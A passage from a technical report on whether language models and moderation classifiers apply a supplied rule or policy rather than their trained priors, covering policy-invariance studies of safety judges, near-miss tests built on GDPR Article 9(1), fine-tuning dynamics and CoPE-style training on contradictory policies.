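In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked models to judge whether an AI agent had behaved safely, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. The switch changed 32% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35% for Gemini 3 Flash, 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and 70.5% for DeepSeek V3.2. All but one of the several hundred changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", the correct direction for a more lenient policy.

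These rates aren't comparable with the OCS scores, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many cases where the human labels depended on how strict the policy was. The lenient policy also differed in tone throughout, with "should avoid" in place of "must not", so a model could respond to the tone without applying any particular clause.

Their study adds two controls that OCS lacks. First, they ran identical prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 mini gave conflicting verdicts in 6.8% of comparisons. An OCS of 0.08 would mean little for a model with that much random variation. Second, they rewrote policies without changing their meaning, which three annotators confirmed. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of random variation. A model's verdicts shouldn't change in response to such rewrites, so a high sensitivity score is good only if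 they stay the same when the meaning does. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts changed no more than random variation would produce.

More specific policy changes are harder. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 265 images with an average of about 7.5 policies each. One policy might allow nudity in medical teaching material, while another bans it everywhere. Annotator models recorded what each image showed, and a program computed the correct verdict from those facts and the policy. The paired score gives a model credit only if it judges the same image correctly under both a policy that allows it and one that blocks it.

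| Model | Single verdicts correct | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |

Random guessing would give a paired score of about 25, and judging only the image would give 0. Some errors must come from misreading the pictures, but people who took the same test got 89% of individual verdicts right.

### Rules and cases that have to be read together

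Changing the rule doesn't eliminate every shortcut. In an early experiment for the detector audit, Sadhu and colleagues paired each case with one permissive rule and one prohibitive rule. A model could get both right by recognising which rule sounded prohibitive, without looking at the case. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46%, 23% and 26% on these pairs, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 87%. The researchers warn against treating these scores as a ranking, since a high score may only reflect greater use of the shortcut.

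They then built a set of 200 groups in which neither the rule nor the case alone is enough to determine the verdict. In one group, a bank may run simplified checks on a dormant retail account below $1,000 and on a dormant institutional account below $5,000. A second rule swaps the two limits. The two cases are a dormant retail account and a dormant institutional account, each holding $2,500. Under the first rule, simplified checks are a violation for the retail account and allowed for the institutional one. Under the second rule, the verdicts are reversed. Each rule and each case appears once with each verdict, so a model has to use both. A model that guesses at random gets all four verdicts right one time in 16, and a model that reads only the rule or only the case never does.

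Llama-3.1-8B got no group entirely right when it had to answer immediately, but it got 74.4% right in a sample of 40 groups when it could reason step by step. *Verdict Without the Rule* also required one-word answers, so its low scores may reflect the answer format as much as the models. The improvement is consistent with the previous section's finding that reasoning can lead a model back to a familiar solution, because the limits here are invented and have no familiar solution.

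The audit also covered Latent Policy Guard, a *policy-conditioned classifier* (a model trained to label content under whatever written policy it is given at the time of use). Sadhu and colleagues took 182 cases that it had flagged as violations, each with a list of policies. Removing the violated policy changed 44.5% of the verdicts to "safe". Replacing it with its permissive counterpart changed only 7.1%, even though the classifier named the right position in the list more than 90% of the time. As in the deletion subset, what the relevant rule allowed made almost no difference to the verdict, so a correct citation is weak evidence that a verdict follows from the cited text.

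Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), who introduced this classifier in *LPG*, had found something similar in other models. When they removed only the violated policy, Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built for custom policies, did so in 36%.

### Invented statutes

Inventing the domain is another way to keep the domain prior out of a test. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, generated statutes from made-up words. In one, subsection (a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or any parkinse. Subsection (b) lists what counts as a soultratessly, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any portle or any frestes. GPT-3 must then decide whether subsection (b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle.

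It doesn't, because portles appear only in (c), but GPT-3's answer was that it did. GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on statutes of this size, compared with 50% for guessing, and did worse when the lists were longer. Including two worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 100% on the simplest statutes and 81% on the most complex ones tested.

In 2,204 of its 2,272 errors with made-up words, GPT-3 applied a provision that did not apply. A domain prior cannot explain this over-inclusion, because made-up words such as "portle" belong to no domain. GPT-3 may have had a general bias toward answering "yes", or it may have inferred that Alexis is a rolang without tracking which subsection made her one. A model that wrongly puts salaries under Article 9(1) might likewise do so for reasons unrelated to finance, so a test has to distinguish those reasons from a prior about finance.

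GPT-3 is obsolete, and later models read such texts far better. In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) asked models to find a provision in an invented statute, or to name the term that it defines. On these four tasks, GPT-4o scored between 90% and 99%, and Claude 3.5, added in a later version of the paper, scored 99% or 100%. The researchers also altered a detail in real US statutes, such as a number, and asked for the text of the provision. GPT-4o returned the altered text 94% of the time and Claude 3.5 97%. Both models did at least as well as they had on unaltered statutes. But these tasks only require looking things up, and the previous section showed that models have little trouble with conflicts when they only have to copy.

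Models still have difficulty applying a whole invented legal system. For *CL-bench*, Dou and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks that depend on material no model saw in training, including the laws and precedents of a fictional country, and found that frontier models struggled. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), twelve methods for getting more out of the supplied text gave only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. The texts average about 10,000 tokens, so length and complexity probably cause many of the failures. Invented material can test whether a model applies an unfamiliar rule, but testing whether it applies a rule that contradicts what it learned in training requires a familiar field.

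### A near-miss test for closed lists

A test for closed lists needs cases on which the list and the domain prior disagree, in both directions.

The first kind is the *near miss*, an item that people in the field would treat as covered but that the list omits. For Article 9(1), these include a salary, a credit card debt, a bank password and a criminal conviction (which the GDPR regulates in a separate article). Other countries' privacy laws, such as those Biéchy and colleagues compared, are a good source of near misses, because some legislatures have included items that Article 9(1) omits.

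The second kind is a listed item that seems harmless, such as a note that Maria had a cold on Tuesday or that Jonas belongs to the train drivers' union. Without these items, a model could get a perfect score by answering "not covered" every time.

Each case then needs a second version of the rule that reverses the correct verdict. The tester adds the item to the list if it is a near miss, or removes it if it is a harmless-looking item that the list covers. A salary record and a note about a cold, each tested under two versions of Article 9(1), make a group of four tests.

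| How the model answers | Salary, article as written | Salary, finances added | Cold, article as written | Cold, health removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the supplied list | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Asks whether the data seems sensitive | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Recites the real Article 9(1) from memory | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
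| Always answers "covered" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Each of the three shortcuts gets exactly two of the four verdicts right, and never both on the same case, so the score should be the share of groups in which a model gets all four right. The pattern of errors also helps in choosing a remedy, because it shows which shortcut a model is using, such as reciting the real article or going by how sensitive the data seems.

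The edits should be as small as possible, since the studies above suggest that models perform better with a missing or irrelevant rule than with a relevant one that has been changed. The tester should also vary the new item's position in the list, so that the model can't succeed by checking only the end.

Some pairs of rules can be taken from real regulations. For example, a hospital discharge date gets opposite verdicts under HIPAA's two lists of identifiers. Because both rules are real, a model can't treat either as a mistake.

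A few controls make the results easier to interpret:

- Neutral cases, such as a shoe size, reveal a general preference for "covered". If a model wrongly includes 30% of near misses and 10% of neutral cases, the domain prior accounts for roughly the 20-point difference.
- Repeated runs and harmless rewrites, such as listing the same items in another order, show how many verdicts change for no good reason.
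- Asking about each near miss without the article shows whether the model has a prior to overcome. If it already thinks that bank passwords need no special protection, that case tests nothing.
- Presenting the same list once as Article 9(1) of the GDPR and once as a company's "Rule A" helps to detect answers from memory.

The prompt should contain the whole rule. Someone with legal training should check every case for an unintended match, like the union dues on the payslip. The test is also worth running both with one-word answers and with reasoning, because that choice changed the results on the bank accounts a lot. A model shouldn't be marked down for warning that the supplied article differs from the official one.

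The tester should also record the model's probabilities where they are available, because OCS misses any effect of the list that is too weak to change the verdict, as in the previous section's salary example. Further training might only need to strengthen such an effect. If the probability is the same under both versions, the list has no measurable effect on that case, and training has to create one.

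## What ordinary fine-tuning teaches

The obvious way to make a model follow rules is supervised fine-tuning on past cases, each paired with the rule and a lawyer's verdict. Accuracy usually rises, but the model may still not be using the rule, because doing so does little to improve its predictions on most collections of past cases.

### How much the rule is worth

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct verdict. The loss is 0 *nats* if that probability was 100%, 0.693 nats if it was 50%, and about 3 nats if it was 5%.

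Suppose the rule and the facts together fully settle every training case. Suppose also that the domain prior, which sees only the facts, gives the right verdict 95% of the time. Without the rule, the best a model can do is to give the prior's verdict a probability of 95% in every case. Its average loss is then:

−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.049 + 0.150 ≈ 0.199 nats

A model that applies the rule perfectly has a loss of 0, so reading the rule can reduce the loss by at most 0.199 nats per case. This maximum depends on how often the prior is right.

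| Prior gives the right verdict | Most that reading the rule can save |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.056 nats |
| 95% | 0.199 nats |
| 90% | 0.325 nats |
| 80% | 0.500 nats |
| 50% | 0.693 nats |

In the previous section, the general-purpose models answered about 90% of the regulatory cases correctly without seeing the rule. If the usual outcome is correct in 95% of cases, a model that starts by giving two possible answers equal probability can cut its loss from 0.693 to 0.199 just by learning what usually happens, which is more than two thirds of the possible improvement.

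The loss on each exception is about 3 nats, so exceptions account for three quarters of the remaining 0.199 nats, and training puts strong pressure on the model to get them right. But this calculation assumes that nothing in the facts identifies the exceptions, and usually something does. If nearly all of them are salary and debt records, the model can learn a new habit of answering "not covered" for those records. It can then reduce its loss almost to 0 without using the list.

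When the training set contains only one rule, such as Article 9(1) as it stands, the facts alone determine every verdict, so a model can predict the verdicts without using the rule. Xu and colleagues, whose distillation experiment came up earlier, prove the equivalent for questions about documents. If each training question has only one document, then for every model that reads the documents there is another that uses only the questions, gives the same answers and has the same loss. The two models' answers differ only when someone changes a document.

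The formula with two pulls shows what this means for a single verdict. For example, two hypothetical models might classify a record of a cancer diagnosis, which is "covered" according to both the prior and Article 9(1).

| | Pull of the prior | Pull of the rule text | "Covered", article as written | "Covered", health removed from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +2.0 | ±1.5 | 97% | 62% |
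| Model B | +3.5 | 0 | 97% | 97% |

Both models have a loss of 0.03 on the training case, so training does not favor A over B. Both give the wrong verdict once health is removed from the list. A firmer instruction might correct A's verdict, but B gives the list no weight.

### An audit with reassigned definitions

Political scientists sort news reports and speeches with a *codebook*, a document that defines each category. These definitions can differ from ordinary usage. Halterman and Keith (2024) note in *Codebook LLMs* that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while another coding scheme explicitly excludes them from its protest category. A model that relies on its general idea of a protest will misclassify these rallies under at least one of the two schemes.

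*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply the definitions in three codebooks by moving each definition to a different label. For example, if the definition of a riot appears under the label "assassination", a model that follows the codebook should label a report of a riot "assassination". A model that answers "riot" has kept the original mapping.

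The researchers used three codebooks: the Consortium's (CCC), one for political violence in Pakistan (BFRS), and one for sentences from party platforms (Manifesto). They ran ten rearrangements of each codebook on 1,000 documents. These results are for Mistral-7B, a small open model, before any fine-tuning on the task.

| Codebook | Categories | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Another label or invalid |
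|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| BFRS | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Manifesto | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

Mistral did no better than chance on CCC, where picking one of the eight labels at random would match the new definition 12.5% of the time. In a smaller test with one rearrangement, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions in 24.5% of CCC and BFRS cases and in none of the Manifesto cases.

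Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset's human labels, producing six models, and repeated the test with the same documents and rearrangements. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Codebook | Mistral: new definition | Mistral: original label | Llama: new definition | Llama: original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | −3.9 | +10.8 | −3.0 | +9.9 |
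| BFRS | −0.2 | +29.4 | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Manifesto | −0.1 | +7.8 | +2.0 | +4.6 |

All six models moved towards the original labels and scored better on the unaltered codebook, which is the score most projects would report. Adherence to the new definitions fell on CCC for both models. It rose reliably only for Llama on Manifesto, where agreement with the original labels rose more than twice as much.

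The 29-point jump on BFRS partly reflects ordinary learning, although it looks like the worst result. Before fine-tuning, about two thirds of Mistral's BFRS answers matched neither mapping, and the increase came almost entirely from those. Fine-tuning taught Mistral to recognise categories it had been confusing. But on CCC, some of the increase came from answers that had followed the new definitions.

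The audit tests swapped labels, not new category boundaries. In Article 9(1), a swap would put the definition of health data under the heading "trade union membership". A real amendment would add an item, remove one or attach a condition, and the labels would keep their usual meanings. Because a swap contradicts the plain meaning of the label, a model could reasonably treat it as a misprint. Tuned models might therefore follow a realistic amendment more often than they followed the swaps in the audit.

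Halterman and Keith ran a test that comes closer to an amendment. They added a note saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. To pass, a model had to answer correctly with both additions, with either one alone and with neither. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly, but the test covered only the untuned models. Without any added condition, Mistral also labelled a promise of financial support for poor students "welfare (or education)", although the codebook excludes education from its welfare category.

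Labelled examples in the prompt have a similar effect to fine-tuning. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral the reassigned definitions together with similar documents from the training set. When those documents carried their old labels, Mistral scored at most 0.025 on the new mapping, where 1 is perfect. With labels changed to match the new definitions, the same documents raised the score to between 0.485 and 0.704. So a company that pastes in an amended article alongside last year's decisions will probably get verdicts that follow the old version.

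### Codebooks the model has not seen

A model that has learned to apply definitions should do better on a codebook it was not trained on. Halterman and Keith expected fine-tuning to have this effect. Each of their training examples contained the whole codebook, a document and the correct label, and they trained the model only on producing the label. Mistral-7B improved on the codebook it was trained on, from 0.53 to 0.82 on BFRS, from 0.65 to 0.72 on CCC and from 0.15 to 0.38 on Manifesto.

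They report that performance on unseen codebooks was "quite poor", even after training on more than one codebook, and that the tuned model was no better at following a codebook than the untuned one. They give no figures, so the size of the failure is unknown. They attribute it to overfitting, which their setup makes likely. When training uses one codebook, its text is identical in every example, so reading it doesn't help the model predict the labels. With two codebooks, the model only has to recognise which one is in use, and it can do that from the content of the document being labelled, such as a report of a bombing in Pakistan.

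Halterman and Keith suspect that many more codebooks would help. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) supports them, at least in a simple setting where models had to rewrite strings of characters. The models could follow unfamiliar instructions once training had included enough different ones, even with few examples of each. Twenty thousand cases under one rule may therefore teach a model less about following rules than a few cases under each of many rules.

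### Imitating a stronger model

Companies often train a small model on a larger one's output instead of on human verdicts. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using questions about scientific papers. They edited one fact in each paper so that the correct answer changed. Their main measure, *evidence bypass*, is how often a model gives the same answer after the edit, among questions it got right with the original paper.

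| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct, original papers | Correct, edited papers | Evidence bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| The larger model's written reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

In *on-policy distillation*, the small model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the larger model would give each next word. This method produced the best score on the original papers and the worst on the edited ones. When the researchers deleted the evidence needed to answer, the tuned model correctly declined 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0%.

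Training on correct answers alone, which is closest to ordinary fine-tuning on verdicts, did the least damage. The fall of 0.7 points on edited papers is too small to be meaningful. Richer training signals came with larger falls, which counts against the idea that imitating a strong model's reasoning will teach a small model to read the rule.

Imitation doesn't have to cause this damage, though. When the researchers showed the larger model, but not the small one, which passage decided the answer, the small model's scores rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%. This method requires someone to mark the decisive passage in every training document. For a closed rule, that is easy when an item matches, but there is no single passage to mark when none does.

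### Reliance on the text rises, then falls

The experiments so far compare models before and after training. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) also tested models during training. They fine-tuned three open models on general collections of instructions and answers, and tested them with prompts that contradicted what the models knew. In one test, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the phrase ended in "heavy". Following the instruction meant answering "heavy" instead of the remembered "fonder".

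Llama2-7B followed the prompt about 30% of the time before fine-tuning. This rose to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared in all three models and with three training datasets. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline.

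The researchers ruled out two other explanations for the model's declining reliance on the prompt. To check whether the model was memorising facts that the test contradicted, they removed every training example that mentioned a country or a capital and tested it on false capitals. To check whether too few examples came with a text to read, they kept only those that did. Reliance on the prompt fell in both cases. It fell even when they trained on a reading-comprehension collection in which the passage always contains the answer.

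The decline depended on whether the model needed the passage to answer. A model has to read the passage to learn that Emmy loved playing the violin, but it may already know that Einstein did. When Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of the examples that were easiest to answer without the passage, the decline almost disappeared, though benchmark scores were also lower.

They explain the timing with a mathematical analysis of a very small model. At first, questions like the one about Emmy have a high loss, so training increases attention to the passage. Once the model answers them well, most of the remaining loss comes from questions like the one about Einstein. The model can reduce that loss by using facts it has already learned about Einstein, so attention shifts back away from the passage. In Llama2-7B, attention to the passage also rose and then fell, although the researchers don't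 claim that this shift caused the change in answers.

In a set of past verdicts where the prior is right 95% of the time, nearly every case is an Einstein case. If the same dynamic applies, a tuned compliance checker follows altered rules best at some early point in training, and a company that keeps the version with the highest accuracy on past cases will probably keep a later one that follows altered rules less well. Saving several versions during training and testing each on a few altered rules takes little extra effort.

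These models are old, but *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka et al., 2026) found something similar in three newer small models. It compared the only-pretrained version of each model with the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. Given a single false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays basketball", the pretrained versions followed it 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned versions only 22% to 37%. When a short, coherent passage made the same claim, every version followed it at least 88% of the time. A statutory list resembles the single sentence more than the passage, since it states what it covers without supporting detail. But the false sentences were about facts, and tuned models may treat a rule differently.

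Fine-tuning seems to change how much weight a model gives the text without impairing its ability to read it. Pandere and colleagues found that largely the same attention components determined whether a model used the text or its memory before and after tuning, but their strengths differed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, asked models to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text. Most did worse after tuning, but much of the loss disappeared when the researchers left out the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. If the ability survives, different training data may be enough to make models use it again.

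### What training on regulatory texts adds

A company might try to correct the domain prior by training the model on the law, official guidance and court decisions. This should remove some errors, because a model that has learned that Article 9(1) omits finances no longer has to overcome the assumption that financial data is sensitive. The model also learns what courts accept as health data, which it needs to match cases to the items on the list.

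But memorizing the article creates a new prior. In the previous section's near-miss test, a model that answers from the memorized article gets every verdict right under the original text and every verdict wrong under the edited versions.

A model that has memorised Article 9(1) may be acceptable for a payroll firm that only applies the current version, at least until the next amendment, but it won't work for a software vendor whose customers write their own rules.

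It is less clear whether more exposure to a law makes it harder to override. The factual studies found that well-known facts are harder to override than obscure ones. Goyal and colleagues' analysis also implies that fine-tuning stores some of the answers it trains on, so the model gradually becomes able to answer those examples without the passage. However, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that in its experiments, rules with more exposure in training were less resistant to contrary evidence, the opposite of what earlier work had suggested.

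How the training presents the text probably matters as much as the amount. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3 on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Every question came with eight documents, and the researchers varied how many came from the question's field. The more relevant the training documents were, the more the models relied on documents afterwards, scoring higher when the documents supported the correct answer and lower when they were misleading or missing. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, likewise found that training with a text in the prompt made models depend more on the supplied text and less on stored knowledge. Both teams treat some of this reliance as a drawback, but it isn't one when the text is a rule the model is meant to follow.

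These results seem to conflict with the decline that Goyal and colleagues observed, since many of their training examples also included a text. The most likely explanation is that only some of the texts added information the model had not already learned. Professional exam questions are hard for small models, so relevant documents help, whereas the decline came from passages that repeated what the model had already learned. If so, the GDPR is poor material for teaching a model to read rules, because it and its commentary appear many times in training data. A company's internal policy that no model has been trained on would be better. Neither study trained on statutes, so this remains a guess.

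A company can check its training set before fine-tuning by running the untuned model on every case without the rule. The cases the model gets right with high confidence teach it little about reading the rule, and dropping some of them follows the filter that worked for Goyal and colleagues. Dropping all of them would be a mistake, because the remaining cases would be mostly those where the prior is wrong, and the model could learn to answer the opposite of its prior, which doesn't require the rule either. Filtering also can't fix a training set with only one rule, because the model will memorize the remaining verdicts after enough repetition. It will keep needing the text only if the rule changes from one example to the next.

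## Training on rules that contradict one another

A developer can change the rule between examples and keep everything else the same. The model sees a salary record with Article 9(1) as written and the verdict "not covered", then the same record with a version of the article that lists finances and the verdict "covered". Because the record is identical in both examples, the model can predict both verdicts only by using the article.

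### The balanced case

Suppose each record is covered under exactly half of the rules it appears with. A model that ignores the rule has to give the record the same probability of "covered", p, every time. Its average loss is:

−(½ × ln p + ½ × ln (1 − p))

A model that relies only on the prior has the highest loss, 0.693 nats per example, when the prior is right 50% of the time and its verdicts are no better than coin tosses. Applying the rule perfectly reduces the loss by that full amount, compared with 0.199 nats when the prior is right 95% of the time.

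The verdicts have to be balanced for each record. If half of the records are always covered and the other half never are, the training set looks balanced overall, but a model can predict every verdict from the records alone.

The two hypothetical models in the previous section classified a cancer diagnosis equally well under the real article, although Model B ignored the list. They would classify the same diagnosis differently under an article that omits health. Such an article is a *counterfactual rule*, a rule altered or invented so that its correct answer differs from the one the domain prior gives.

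| | Pull of the prior | Pull of the rule text | Loss, article as written | Loss, health removed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +2.0 | ±1.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Model B | +3.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.53 | 1.78 |

Model B now does much worse than a model that always predicts 50%, so the training signal to change it is strong. Model A can improve in two ways. Its average loss would be 0.20 if its prior fell to 0, and 0.06 if its prior stayed at +2.0 and the pull of the rule text grew to ±4.0. Training may therefore teach the model to give the list more weight without changing its belief that health data is sensitive. That belief could then influence its answers again when a prompt contains a vague rule or no rule.

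### A training set built from Article 9(1)

Here is a small training set with four records and four versions of the article.

| Record | As written | Finances added | Health removed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €3,400 a month | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A cold on Tuesday | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Membership of a trade union | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
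| Shoe size | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The version with both changes balances the verdicts. Without it, the salary would be covered under one of the three remaining versions and the cold under two. A model that ignored the article could then get two thirds of those verdicts right, with a loss of 0.637 nats.

The union membership and shoe size records guard against the opposite shortcut of looking only at the article. If the salary and the cold were the only records, a model could get at least 75% of the verdicts right by answering "covered" whenever the list has grown and "not covered" whenever it has shrunk. With all four records, a model that uses only the article can get at most 62.5% right.

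With only four versions, a model can recognise each one and memorise the sixteen verdicts. Halterman and Keith's attempt with two codebooks may have failed for this reason. A developer can create many more versions by varying which items are on the list. Article 9(1) lists eight kinds of data, counting each pair such as "racial or ethnic origin" as one. Adding four near misses, such as bank passwords, makes twelve items, and if each can be on or off the list, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible lists. The developer can also keep a few items out of training to test whether the model has learned something general.

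Even then, a model might only check whether the list contains a word related to the record. Some versions should therefore mention the record's subject without covering the record, such as "data concerning health, except minor illnesses", which covers a cancer diagnosis but not the cold.

### How CoPE was built

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) have tried this method on online posts. Their paper *CoPE*, written with researchers at Stanford, describes a classifier that receives a written policy and a post and answers 1 if the post falls under the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, a company that sells access to the model and so has a commercial interest in the results.

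They call the method *Contradictory Example Training*. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, they wrote a moderately strict policy with many inclusions and exceptions. They then added or removed inclusions and exceptions to make four variations, from very permissive to very strict, each with its own wording. For some subjects, they also made three to five smaller variants of each policy by deleting a category or definition and leaving the rest unchanged. This produced about 15 to 25 policies for a subject, all applied to the same posts.

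The smaller variants are the most relevant to closed lists. When two hate speech policies are identical except that one leaves out a protected group, it doesn't help a model to recognise a strict policy by its overall tone and flag more posts.

The method only works if each policy settles each case. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a policy that prohibits "offensive content about protected groups". Someone has to decide what counts as offensive, and a model can predict those decisions from common attitudes without using the policy. A policy that defines violence and names the protected groups leaves much less to judgement. The team also avoided policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what an author intended.

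They used a procedure called *Binocular Labeling* to find unclear passages and label the posts:

1. The team writes a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both wordings.
3. People review only the posts on which the two sets of labels disagree, and decide which label follows the policy more faithfully.
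4. The team clarifies the policy and repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of flagged posts that fall under the policy, and *recall*, the share of posts under the policy that the model flags. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model can't get a high score by flagging everything or almost nothing.

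If one version of a rule says "data concerning health" and another says "information about a person's medical condition", a gym membership might get different labels under the two versions. If it does, the drafters know they have to decide whether the rule covers gym memberships.

But the two sets of labels can agree and still be wrong. If the labelling tool tends to treat financial data as sensitive, it may label a salary "covered" under both wordings of Article 9(1), and the error would go into the training set without anyone reviewing the record. The paper also describes the 0.9 threshold as agreement among people, but its procedure compares two sets of labels from the same tool.

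The team then trained Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters, on the combined policies, posts and labels. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### What CoPE's results show

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the model on posts and policy variants they had kept out of training, and on Ethos, a public collection of hate speech. The table gives F1 scores.

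| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model, in every row. GPT-4o scored very low on harassment because it found only 17% of the violations, though every post it flagged was a violation.

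The Ethos result is weak evidence of policy following, because LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma, two classifiers with fixed categories, scored 83% and 82%. An ordinary idea of hate speech seems to be enough to do well on that test.

The larger gap in the evidence is that the team didn't train a second model on the same posts with only one policy per subject. CoPE may have improved because the policies contradicted one another, or simply because it was trained on many well-labelled posts.

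Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for a successor released in 2026, gives a slightly better comparison. The successor uses the same training method on a newer model, Gemma 4, and the documentation includes F1 scores for Gemma 4 without this training. The scores come from a new test set with policies that were not in the successor's training data.

| Subject | CoPE-B | Gemma 4, untuned | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
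|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Toxic speech | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Violence | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Training raised the average score by 5 points but lowered the scores for drugs and sexual content. The biggest gains were in toxic speech and violence. The toxic speech result is the most interesting for closed rules because the CoPE project defines "toxicity" as only incivility towards other people in the conversation, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. GPT-5.4 found every violation but was over-inclusive, since only 41% of the posts it flagged were violations. Training raised Gemma 4's precision from 48% to 76% but lowered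 its recall from 100% to 85%.

This evidence has three weaknesses. The recall figures for toxic speech and violence move in steps of about 3 points, which suggests that each test had only 30 to 40 violating posts. Zentropi also produced the labels for both training and testing, so the trained model had a chance to learn how the company resolves close calls, and the other models didn't. An F1 score also doesn't show how often a model changes its verdict on the same post when the policy changes. Zentropi says it will publish a separate test of this.

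### Hiding names and changing the question

Before CoPE, researchers had tried to make a model use definitions by removing anything else it could rely on. In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) trained a model to mark people, diseases and other things in a text according to written guidelines. The guidelines matter because datasets disagree about what to mark. For example, one of theirs counts pronouns as persons and another does not.

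The researchers replaced label names such as "Person" with placeholders such as "LABEL_1" so the model couldn't rely on the names. They also paraphrased the definitions, shuffled their order and varied the examples in them. They deleted some labels from both the guidelines and the expected answers.

On datasets that the model had not seen in training, guidelines raised the average F1 score from 42.3% to 55.3%. Hiding the names helped surprisingly little, since the score without it was 54.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The effect of paraphrasing was also small enough to be chance. Deleting labels had a small but statistically significant effect, and the score without it was 54.0%. Leaving the examples out of the guidelines lowered the score the most, to 49.9%.

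Of these changes, only deleting labels alters the correct answer. Once "Person" is removed from the guidelines, the model has to stop marking people, just as it has to stop treating a cold as covered once health is removed from Article 9(1). The other changes make shortcuts harder to use, but they never penalise a model for giving its usual answer.

The model still often labelled political parties as organisations, even when the guidelines had a separate label for parties, because its training datasets had always labelled them that way. It also labelled scientists as "Person" when the guidelines limited that label to people who weren't scientists. Sainz and colleagues suggest training on more datasets, and the balanced case suggests that only some of these should label parties as organisations.

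*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter classifier to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Does this content promote violence?" A language model created training examples by rewriting a harmless text so that it fell into one harmful category but not a closely related one, then writing a question about each category. The same rewritten text appeared once with each question, and the correct answer was "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A classifier that only detects harmful text gets one of the two wrong.

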